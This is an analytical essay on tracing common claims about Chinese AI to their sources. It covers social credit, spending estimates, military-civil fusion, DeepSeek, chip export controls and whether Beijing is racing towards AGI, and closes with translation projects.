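Specialists put different weight on the wording of the October announcement. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics relied on the text, stressing that export control is not an export ban in most cases, according to China Money Network's summary of his remarks. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, based her reading on the timing, a few weeks after Xi's visit to the United States, and took the announcement as a sign that the trade truce with Washington was fragile. Both could be right. The text is the better evidence of what a company must do. The ministry also called the measure routine and said it targeted no country, but a ministry would probably call such a measure routine whatever its motive.

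The older disagreement is about how much to read into the words of top leaders. Michael Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) showed how closely the Party manages its set phrases, which gives readers a reason to treat small changes in them as deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) found that much of the content of China's early AI rules came from below the top leadership. The Party's old worries about online content first prompted the rules, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers then argued over what the rules should be. On that account, a researcher can learn from a Politburo phrase which subjects officials will work on, but much less about what they will decide.

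The export draft fits the Carnegie account fairly well. In July, three months before the draft appeared, the consultancy Trivium China devoted a podcast to reported talks about export controls between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The ministry has since confirmed that it consulted major companies. Those companies earn money abroad by selling online access, which may well be why the draft does not restrict it. A researcher who read only leaders' speeches would have missed these talks. But Carnegie's cases were rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and mid-level officials may have less freedom over export controls, which directly affect relations with Washington.

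## Tracing common claims about Chinese AI to their sources

Claims about China often reach an English-language paper second- or third-hand, and they can change a little each time someone repeats them. A researcher can check one by working backwards with four questions:

1. What exactly did the author claim? The answer should include the unit, the year, and whether the claim concerns a plan, a forecast or something that already exists.
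2. Where did the claim come from? This means following citations until they lead to someone with evidence, or to someone who offers none.
3. What is in the primary source, such as the Chinese document, the budget or the technical report?
4. Which skill would have caught the difference?

The reason for an error also matters, because hiring a specialist will help if the author lacked knowledge but won't help much if the author was in a hurry or had a reason to prefer the wrong answer. Specialists have called all five claims below wrong or overstated, though some of their corrections also contain errors.

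### Social credit as a nationwide AI score

In May 2015 a user of the web forum MetaFilter posted *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data*. According to the post, China was already building a system that would give each of its 1.3 billion citizens a score based on factors such as finances, criminal record and social media behaviour. The text apparently came from a story in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Techdirt's *The Great Database of China* repeated the same story. By October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence was describing "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

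The primary source on China's social credit system is the State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). Most of it concerns fraud and broken promises in specific areas, such as food safety, tax and unpaid wages on building sites. Agencies were to record violations, share the records and blacklist serious offenders. In *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real*, Horsley traced the idea of a single score to several confusions. Reporters mixed up the state system with Sesame Credit, a private rewards scheme run by Ant Financial, and with scoring pilots in a few dozen towns and cities. Translators also often rendered the Chinese term for credit reporting (信用征信) as "credit scoring" (信用评分).

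Some of the social credit pilots were as intrusive as the headlines suggested. The city of Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government. But according to Brussee's *China’s social credit score*, the central authorities had ruled by 2019 that scores could not be used to penalise citizens, and the surviving schemes only give rewards. The system never used much AI. DigiChina's *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* could document only one automated function, which flagged names that appeared three or more times on departments' scrutiny lists. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, called the system the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring systems in *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*.

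Brussee, a specialist at MERICS, goes too far in the other direction when he writes that the main blueprints made no reference to large-scale scoring of individuals. The 2014 outline calls on officials to evaluate "the online behaviour of netizens", "record their credit rank", and blacklist people who spread rumours online. The Chinese for "credit rank", 信用等级, suggests a grade more than a running score, but it applies to individuals, potentially hundreds of millions of them. The 2015 journalists' claims therefore had a basis in the outline, but they mistakenly reported a plan's ambition as a system under construction. Someone who knew how Chinese plans work would have caught the error.

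De Volkskrant had also consulted a specialist, Rogier Creemers, who translated the outline. It quoted him inviting readers to imagine a Chinese person rating a doctor or a professor. In a later MERICS interview, *The social credit system*, Creemers criticised sloppy reporting that confused the government's system with Sesame Credit, which does include user ratings. A lack of expertise therefore doesn't explain the original story well. Brussee thinks the myth lasted because it expressed Western anxieties about technology at home, and for Pence it was also politically useful.

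Corrections also go out of date. Horsley wrote in 2018 that the social credit system did not itself produce grades. Government departments will grade companies from A to D at least once a year under the State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). The plan does not cover individual citizens, and the national social credit law was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. Camera networks are a better example of AI used against Chinese citizens. Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that the company SenseTime sells police software that can follow a person across a city by clothing or gait, without seeing the face.

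### Seventy billion dollars of government spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated in a speech that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not limit the figure to government money or to research, and the method behind it isn't public. A year later, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development. Readers could easily conclude that Beijing was outspending Washington by more than ten to one.

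In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced the figure to the speech and then made their own estimate for 2018. They started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts, which list R&D but not AI, so they had to estimate what share of each category went to AI.

| Category | Total in 2018 (billion yuan) | Share on AI | AI R&D (billion yuan) |
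|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence R&D | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

For basic research, the researchers searched the grants of China's main science foundation for AI keywords and found that matching grants received 3.1 percent of the money. According to the foundation's own statistics, the share was 1.2 percent for AI alone and 3.2 percent with automation included. For applied work, they read 40 calls for proposals from a national R&D programme, which described 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 were about AI under a strict definition and 85 under a broader one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure.

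The defence figure is the weakest. The ministry's science total includes 308.8 billion yuan that it doesn't assign to any line. Acharya and Arnold treated all of this as military spending to get an upper limit. They assumed that about 60 percent was R&D and that AI's share was roughly the same as in civilian research. They warned readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, which was a few billion dollars and at most about ten billion. They had low to moderate confidence in that estimate and more confidence in ruling out tens of billions. The US planned to spend a similar amount in 2020, with $4 billion for the Pentagon and nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies.

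Many comparisons also include state-backed investment funds, whose spending on AI is similarly much smaller than their announced targets. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese funds had typically raised no more than a third of their targets, which leaves $209 billion. If the 48 funds invested a fifth of that each year, a fast pace, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018 across all technologies. On generous assumptions, $2 billion to $8 billion of that went to AI companies, and only part of it would have paid for research.

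A second team, at the Science & Technology Policy Institute, reached a lower bound of $138 million for non-defence AI R&D. It counted only spending that was at least partly comparable with the US government's and left out related fields such as robotics. The upper CSET figure is about sixty times larger, so anyone who cites a number for Chinese AI spending has to say what it counts. The CSET estimate is for 2018, and using it for 2026 would be as wrong as not saying what it counts.

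A reader could spot the original error without knowing Chinese, by opening the transcript and noticing that "total spending" had become government R&D. Producing a better number required Chinese and knowledge of how the finance ministry labels its accounts. Haste seems the most likely cause of the error, and it helped that a large figure suited anyone who wanted a bigger American budget. According to Computing's *China is not dramatically outspending the US government on AI research*, the US National Security Commission on AI also reported in 2019 that China was spending more, and such reports added to fears in Washington of losing an arms race.

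### Military-civil fusion as automatic army access

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is a Chinese policy to bring the civilian economy and the defence industry closer together. American officials have described it as a legal duty. Pence said that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that they must do so "under penalty of law". The investor Peter Thiel claimed that an amendment to China's constitution required researchers to share all their work with the army.

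*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, found no such law. Thiel had apparently confused the national constitution with the Communist Party's, which binds only Party members. The Party revised its constitution in 2017 to include fusion in a list of strategies, alongside rural revitalisation and sustainable development. China's legislature had a draft law on fusion by 2018 but made little progress with it, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back.

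Several security laws impose broad duties to assist the state, and Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state could seize a technology it badly wanted without any law. They doubt that it can run a defence industry that way. Companies stall even under direct orders. When the internet regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, Didi handed over paper printouts. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Defence licensing rules also exclude companies with foreign investors.

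Citing only the 2 percent figure from the 2021 report understates how much the Chinese army now buys from private AI suppliers. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of them reported no state ownership, though state-owned companies and defence-linked institutes made up eleven of the top fifteen winners. The two findings are compatible because the 2 percent is a share of all private high-tech companies, while the three-quarters is a share of successful bidders.

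The contracts also show that the army gets the technology mostly by advertising for bids and paying suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes tenders that are surprisingly open about sensitive needs, probably because the army wants bids from commercial companies it doesn't normally deal with. It would have little reason to publish these tenders if it had automatic access to every company.

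A student of Chinese politics would have caught Thiel's error quickly. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for Pence and Pompeo, who had whole departments to ask. Kania and Laskai (2021), in Defense One, blamed the Trump administration's "oft-hyperbolic messaging", and the claim helped justify policies the administration wanted. One was a May 2020 order restricting visas for Chinese researchers. The order defined military-civil fusion as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology, which describes technology transfer in general, so officials who applied it would have been looking for the wrong thing. None of this makes military-civil fusion harmless. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States.

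### The surprise at DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Many commentators repeated the claims that DeepSeek had come from nowhere and had matched the American leaders for less than $6 million.

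The cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It stated that this covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1. The report was in English and had been public for a month. Someone who knew how AI labs account for training costs could have caught this error without any expertise on China.

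People who followed Chinese industry already knew DeepSeek. In mid-2024, Huang had told 80,000 Hours that the company's previous model, V2, was "quite impressive in terms of engineering", and named Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot as rivals that were also nearing the level of GPT-4. He described a price war in which Chinese companies had cut prices by 90 percent or more. He was also rightly sceptical of inflated claims, pointing out that Baidu's model had not matched GPT-4 in use, although Baidu said it did.

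Even so, Huang misjudged how far behind China was. He estimated one and a half to two years, and credited American export controls with opening a gap wide enough that the US could regulate AI without worrying about China catching up. But OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Huang had measured from the training of GPT-4 in 2022 to the arrival of Chinese models of similar quality in 2024. That is a fair measure of how long China took to match GPT-4, but it gives little idea of how fast a competent follower can copy the next advance. Huang did call it an open question whether Chinese labs could keep up their pace.

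Huang had studied industrial policy in Beijing and worked on semiconductors at the RAND Corporation, so more China expertise of the usual kind would not have fixed the estimate. Most investors and commentators had simply not been paying attention until the share price moved.

### Forecasts about chip controls

Many people in AI governance expected limits on computing power, or compute, to hold Chinese labs back. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, attacks both the forecast and its proponents in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written for The Cairo Review in mid-2025. He says AI alignment circles popularised the idea of compute as a chokepoint, at first to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it, and that China became the target around 2021 and 2022. On his account, CSET, whose major donors include Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective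 altruism, promoted the idea, and its former staff took it into the White House and the Commerce Department. The US imposed its first sweeping controls in October 2022. Triolo says nobody had brought together people who understood China's politics and economy, the chip supply chain and the companies' product plans.

The sources don't support parts of this history. Triolo credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an indirect source of the idea, but in a footnote he quotes Bostrom's judgment that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from controlling most of the world's compute. CSET had people who could study China. Its 2019 spending estimate relied on Chinese budget documents, and it was expanding its translation work at the time. The charge that it lacked expertise is more plausible if it concerns knowledge of the chip industry and its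 supply chains.

Specialists who correct exaggerated claims about military-civil fusion can exaggerate in the other direction. Triolo, for example, writes that the companies building China's most advanced models have "little or no links" to the military. But four years earlier, Kania and Laskai wrote that Baidu ran a joint laboratory with a state defence conglomerate, reportedly working on AI for command and control.

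He expected Chinese labs to have enough compute for at least two more generations of models, and they have kept releasing strong ones. He also expected the pressure from controls to ease as domestic chips became available, but the labs' statements in 2026 suggest that it hasn't eased much yet. In January, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 percent. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, it warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited how much use it could support, and said it expected to cut prices once Huawei's next chips arrived in quantity.

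These statements are some evidence because a company has little to gain from telling customers that it can't serve them. They don't show that controls are the only cause. American companies also spend far more, and Huang observed that China spreads its chips across many competing labs. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

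A strong Chinese model is poor evidence that US chip export controls have failed, since nobody knows what the same lab would have built with more chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls and that Washington banned a year later, after Chinese companies had stockpiled it. Because stockpiles delay the effects of a ban, people who declared the controls a success in 2024 or a failure in January 2025 spoke too soon. Knowledge of chip inventories and training schedules would have helped them more than fluent Chinese.

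Incentives affected this argument as well. Anthropic wants strict controls on its Chinese competitors, and Triolo's clients include companies that do business in China. But Triolo's strongest objections are that the controls reduce American chip companies' revenue, led China to retaliate by limiting rare earth exports, and damage cooperation on AI safety. These objections don't depend on whether the controls slow Chinese labs, and would apply even if every forecast about compute had been right.

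## Judging whether China is racing to build AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, recommended that the United States race to build AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

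One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the US build it. Other passages discuss Chinese AI. The Decoder highlighted AI's role in China's military plans and China's lead in the number of research articles, but neither shows that Beijing wants AGI.

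Lovely also found that the commission made basic errors about AI. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. The commission's definition of AGI contradicts itself, since it covers systems "as good as" humans but also requires them to beat the sharpest human minds at every task. No job title on the commission's staff list mentions technology. Here the specialists on China lacked knowledge of AI, which is the reverse of the usual problem in AI governance.

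The commission had limited access to China as well. Its official trips abroad in 2024 were to Taiwan and Japan. A delegation visited China in July 2026, the first in seven years. Its leader, Michael Kuiken, complained that it did not get many of the meetings it wanted, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). Denis Simon explained in Guancha that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in American policy, so a Chinese technology executive has little to gain from speaking to it frankly.

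### Replies to Lovely

One reader objected that a public plan from 2017, which Lovely had quoted at length, is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. The reader also thought the technical errors were irrelevant, because someone can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely answered that the article also cited later events, and that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing. It would be if the commission had searched hard, but it probably didn't, since AGI appears only in the recommendations. The lack of evidence therefore probably reflects the commission's limited search more than China's intentions.

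The commission also received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so it may have known more than it published. Kuiken's defence of the idea makes it less likely that it did. In an interview with Axios (2025), he recalled telling fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence community to report that China was further ahead than they thought. This is a different argument from Helberg's. It would justify an American programme even if China had none, and no evidence about China could count against it.

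The commission has since emphasised other issues. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. None of the ten chapters in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has AGI in its title, and the two on technology cover data and the AI supply chain.

The dispute is partly about what "racing" means. It can mean that Chinese companies want to build AGI, that the leadership has made AGI a national goal, that the state is paying for a crash programme, or only that Chinese models are close behind American ones. Companies can want AGI without a crash programme, and a country's models can be close behind without either the ambition or the programme.

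### Plans and leaders' statements

The State Council's 2017 *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* set the goals of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 and building a 1 trillion yuan AI industry. Lovely put the industry target at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars and compared it with a commercial forecast for 2030 of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. On those numbers, the plan looks like ordinary industrial policy.

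The comparison is rough because the 1 trillion yuan target covers only the "core" AI industry. The State Council set another target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, and commercial forecasters each define the industry differently. Lovely's conclusion still holds, since a sales target of any size is an odd way to direct an AGI project. The plan's age is a bigger problem, because officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what their successors think about AGI.

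Later documents are more useful but no more decisive. The Politburo's 2023 readout used a term, 通用人工智能, that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and a full chapter on computing power. But a government that wanted AI in every factory would mention it about as often as one that wanted AGI. It would be more informative to find each use of 通用人工智能 in the plan's Chinese text and check whether the plan assigns it a ministry and a deadline.

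VandeHei also reports a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. That claim links to the State Council's August 2025 opinions on "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy. The 90 percent target there is much narrower, covering the uptake of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. Both versions of the goal concern using AI rather than building AGI.

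The most striking recent text is a mid-November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports its warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might come to pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it and put humanity's existence in danger. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. However, some Chinese readers take the term, 智能爆发, as a looser "intelligence burst", and the article doesn't call for a slowdown. Two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China isn't alarmed about rogue AI ending humanity. That summary was probably too sweeping, though opinion in Beijing may instead have changed quickly.

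People who expect an intelligence explosion may want their own country to reach it first, or want everyone to stop. So the *Qiushi* article is better evidence of what people near the leadership think is possible than of what they plan to do.

### Companies, money and computing power

The best evidence that anyone in China is racing to build AGI comes from company executives. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from early 2026, reports that the Chinese industry talks less about AGI than its American rivals do, but names DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions. Wu told an Alibaba conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence.

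Such talk has become more common. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, said at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) connects this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help. The start-up Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu is a clear counterexample.

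Founders have reasons to talk this way whatever they believe, since the promise of AGI attracts researchers and investors. Their aims are also not the government's. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. Within weeks of R1's release, Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, so China's leaders have since heard from someone who wants to build AGI. The main public policy that followed was AI Plus.

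By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, about twelve times what Alibaba plans to spend over three years. In a reply that Lovely added to the article, the writer Gwern relayed what investors, researchers and officials in Beijing and Shanghai had told the physicist Steve Hsu in 2024. They said that nobody was willing to spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the top, and many assumed that China could catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough. Hsu's account is more credible because he had long predicted that China would overtake the West, but it is still one visitor's impression, reported second-hand, and it predates R1.

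Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
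| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A gap of this size would make it hard for China to win a race that depended on computing power, but China could still be trying. Beijing's restrictions on chip imports are better evidence of its intentions. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government limited purchases to protect its chip industry. In spring 2026, Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. A government that thought AGI was two years away and would decide the balance of power would probably let its labs buy the chips. The restrictions make more sense if Beijing expects a long contest. They are strong evidence against an official sprint to AGI, but they don't rule out a slower effort on Chinese hardware.

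### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some of the Chinese government's most senior advisers take the dangers of very powerful AI seriously. Several of them helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of CnAISDA based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents.

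CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, although several members do. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, describes it as a "research network" and puts development before safety, while the English name puts safety first.

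Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, is one of the people behind it. He said at a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan, another central figure, advises the State Council. So at least some people with influence in Beijing think about AGI.

CnAISDA is weaker evidence about what the leadership intends. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. Having a safety institute also doesn't rule out racing, since the United States founded one while its companies were competing to build AGI. CnAISDA would be much better evidence of restraint if it could delay a Chinese model's release, but it had no power to do so in 2025.

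### Diffusion or a separate route to AGI

Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan are among the analysts who think Beijing mainly wants diffusion, the spread of AI through industry and daily life. Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because officials reward this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued similarly in The Wire China in 2025. They found no sign of a Manhattan Project-type investment, and wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw today's AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

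William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET start from similar doubts among Chinese scientists but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), they and two colleagues argue that China is pursuing general AI by several routes at once, including brain-inspired designs, while Western companies have bet mostly on language models. Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing is a good example of this broader approach. Hannas and Chang have also studied Wuhan and see its use of AI in factories and public services as a path to AGI, because the systems learn from the physical world. If they are right, putting a robot on a production line can both spread AI through the economy and help develop AGI.

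The two camps agree on much of the evidence but differ on whether Chinese leaders share the scientists' ambitions and whether the alternative routes get enough money to matter. Scientists who apply for state funds have a reason to promise general intelligence, so published aims are weak evidence without budget figures. A researcher could apply CSET's method for estimating AI research spending to brain-inspired AI. Until someone does, the diffusion view better fits the public targets and the chip policy. But Hannas and Chang are right that an analyst who looks only for a Chinese OpenAI could overlook a different kind of programme.

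Diffusion can also alarm people in Washington. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described their open release as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Graylin attributes the open releases to commercial competition. For example, Alibaba wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Either explanation could be true even if Beijing is not seeking AGI.

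Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and wants more cooperation. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In his analogy, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. This assumes that no country can build superintelligence alone, which people who favour a race deny.

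### China in AI safety writing

The best-known argument in AI safety writing that China will race to build AGI is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that Beijing would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what AGI meant, but he didn't claim that it was already racing. He thought China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing American labs' methods, so he wanted much tighter security at the labs and, eventually, a government-led AGI project. Later events can test his prediction, but evidence that China wasn't racing in 2024 doesn't refute it.

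The evidence so far is mixed. Liang's meetings with Li and Xi suggest that China's leaders were paying attention by early 2025, but no crash programme has become public. China can certainly build power stations, and VandeHei cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. Rhodium's figures show that chips are the constraint. The main public accusation of theft is distillation, which is easier than stealing the model or the methods behind it, so it provides little evidence about whether Chinese spies could steal either.

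Some of Aschenbrenner's critics were no better informed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, suggested that his essays crudely treated the Chinese Communist Party as another Soviet Union, but the poster admitted to having read only summaries of them and to being no expert on China. In reply, another user quoted a CNAS report that called China an especially likely source of AI catastrophes because of its record of mismanaging crises and censoring news of accidents. That argument doesn't depend on whether China is pursuing AGI, since a government can deploy ordinary AI recklessly. But the quoted passage also refers to a "sprint to lead the world in AI by 2030", which makes the target in China's 2017 plan sound more urgent than the plan itself does.

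People who want to slow AI down have an incentive to believe that China isn't racing to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from advanced AI, and Loke say American companies use fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They may well be right, but even if China isn't racing, it wouldn't necessarily agree to a pause. The people Hsu met were content to let Americans take the risks and then copy the results, and a country with that strategy gains little from asking the leader to stop.

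### Signs of a change in policy

Evidence should change a reader's mind only if it is more likely under one view than the other. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing has a serious national AGI programme. A new chapter on computing power might have a 95 percent chance of appearing if the programme exists and a 90 percent chance if it doesn't, so seeing it would raise the estimate only to 21 percent. An order for rival labs to pool their best chips might have a 40 percent chance with a programme and a 4 percent chance without one, so seeing it would raise the estimate to 71 percent. These numbers are invented, but a reader who writes down their own before a document comes out will find it harder to treat every Chinese announcement as confirmation.

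| Sign of a move towards an AGI race | Where it would appear | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders define 通用人工智能 as human-level AI and give a ministry a deadline for it | Politburo readouts, State Council plans | Officials adopt a fashionable term |
| The state gives one lab, or a group of labs, most of the best chips | Company filings, procurement notices, interviews | A chip shortage forces rationing |
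| Beijing lifts its limits on buying American chips for frontier training | Customs data, Nvidia's accounts | Domestic chips disappoint, or a trade deal requires it |
| Leading labs stop publishing research and releasing open models | Technical reports, export licensing decisions | Companies want more revenue |
| Officials restrict travel by leading AI researchers | Conference attendance, interviews | Companies fear losing staff or trade secrets |

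Two or three of these signs together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone, because each has a different innocent explanation. Another speech by a founder would add very little. A secret programme might avoid official documents, but it would still need chips, electricity and researchers, so evidence on those deserves the most weight.

Policy could also move towards restraint. CnAISDA or a ministry might gain the power to test models for loss of control and block their release, or the Politburo might repeat the language from *Qiushi* in a readout and add an order. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The Chinese record adds little detail, so a published text with the same commitments in English and Chinese would be much stronger evidence.

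## Using translation projects and machine translation

From 1974 to 2013, the American public could read foreign news that the CIA had translated for government use. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) supplied a broad selection every day, in later years through a paid database, and scholars cited it in many articles and dissertations. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014) reports that officials once promoted this access. In 1992 the service's deputy director, J. Niles Riddel, said its government customers strongly supported public access because they valued the work of outside scholars.

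The CIA ended public access to its translation feed on 31 December 2013. A spokesman said the feed was outdated and too expensive to modernise, and that people could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. The agency kept translating for officials through the Open Source Center, which had replaced FBIS in 2004. The centre was renamed in 2015 but stayed closed to the public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015). Cheng's *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* (2020) notes that by 2020 its material was available only on government-approved computers.

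Some members of Congress want a public translation service again. Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China* describes a 2021 bill for a translation centre modelled on FBIS, with $80 million a year until 2026. Two of its sponsors, Joaquin Castro and Mike Gallagher, introduced a new version with Senator Tammy Baldwin in April 2024. Besides translations, the centre would have published biographies of leaders, definitions of important phrases and notes on how policies had changed (Office of Joaquin Castro, *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act*, 2024). ProPublica's record of the House bill, *H.R.7942* (2024), lists no action after the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced. In July 2026, Seth wrote in the South China Morning Post that there was still only a disjointed network of government programmes, think tanks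 and independent researchers.

### Private translation projects

Learning enough Chinese to read policy documents takes years, so most people in AI governance depend on a handful of private translation projects. One of them, the ChinAI newsletter, grew out of an internship at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre was just starting up and listed Chinese as a preferred skill for interns. Jeffrey Ding, then a master's student at Oxford, joined and began a report on Chinese AI. He told McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that he kept finding texts few Western analysts had read, including a 500-page book on AI strategy by Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. He emailed translated chapters to colleagues, who liked them, and by spring 2018 the emails had become a newsletter.

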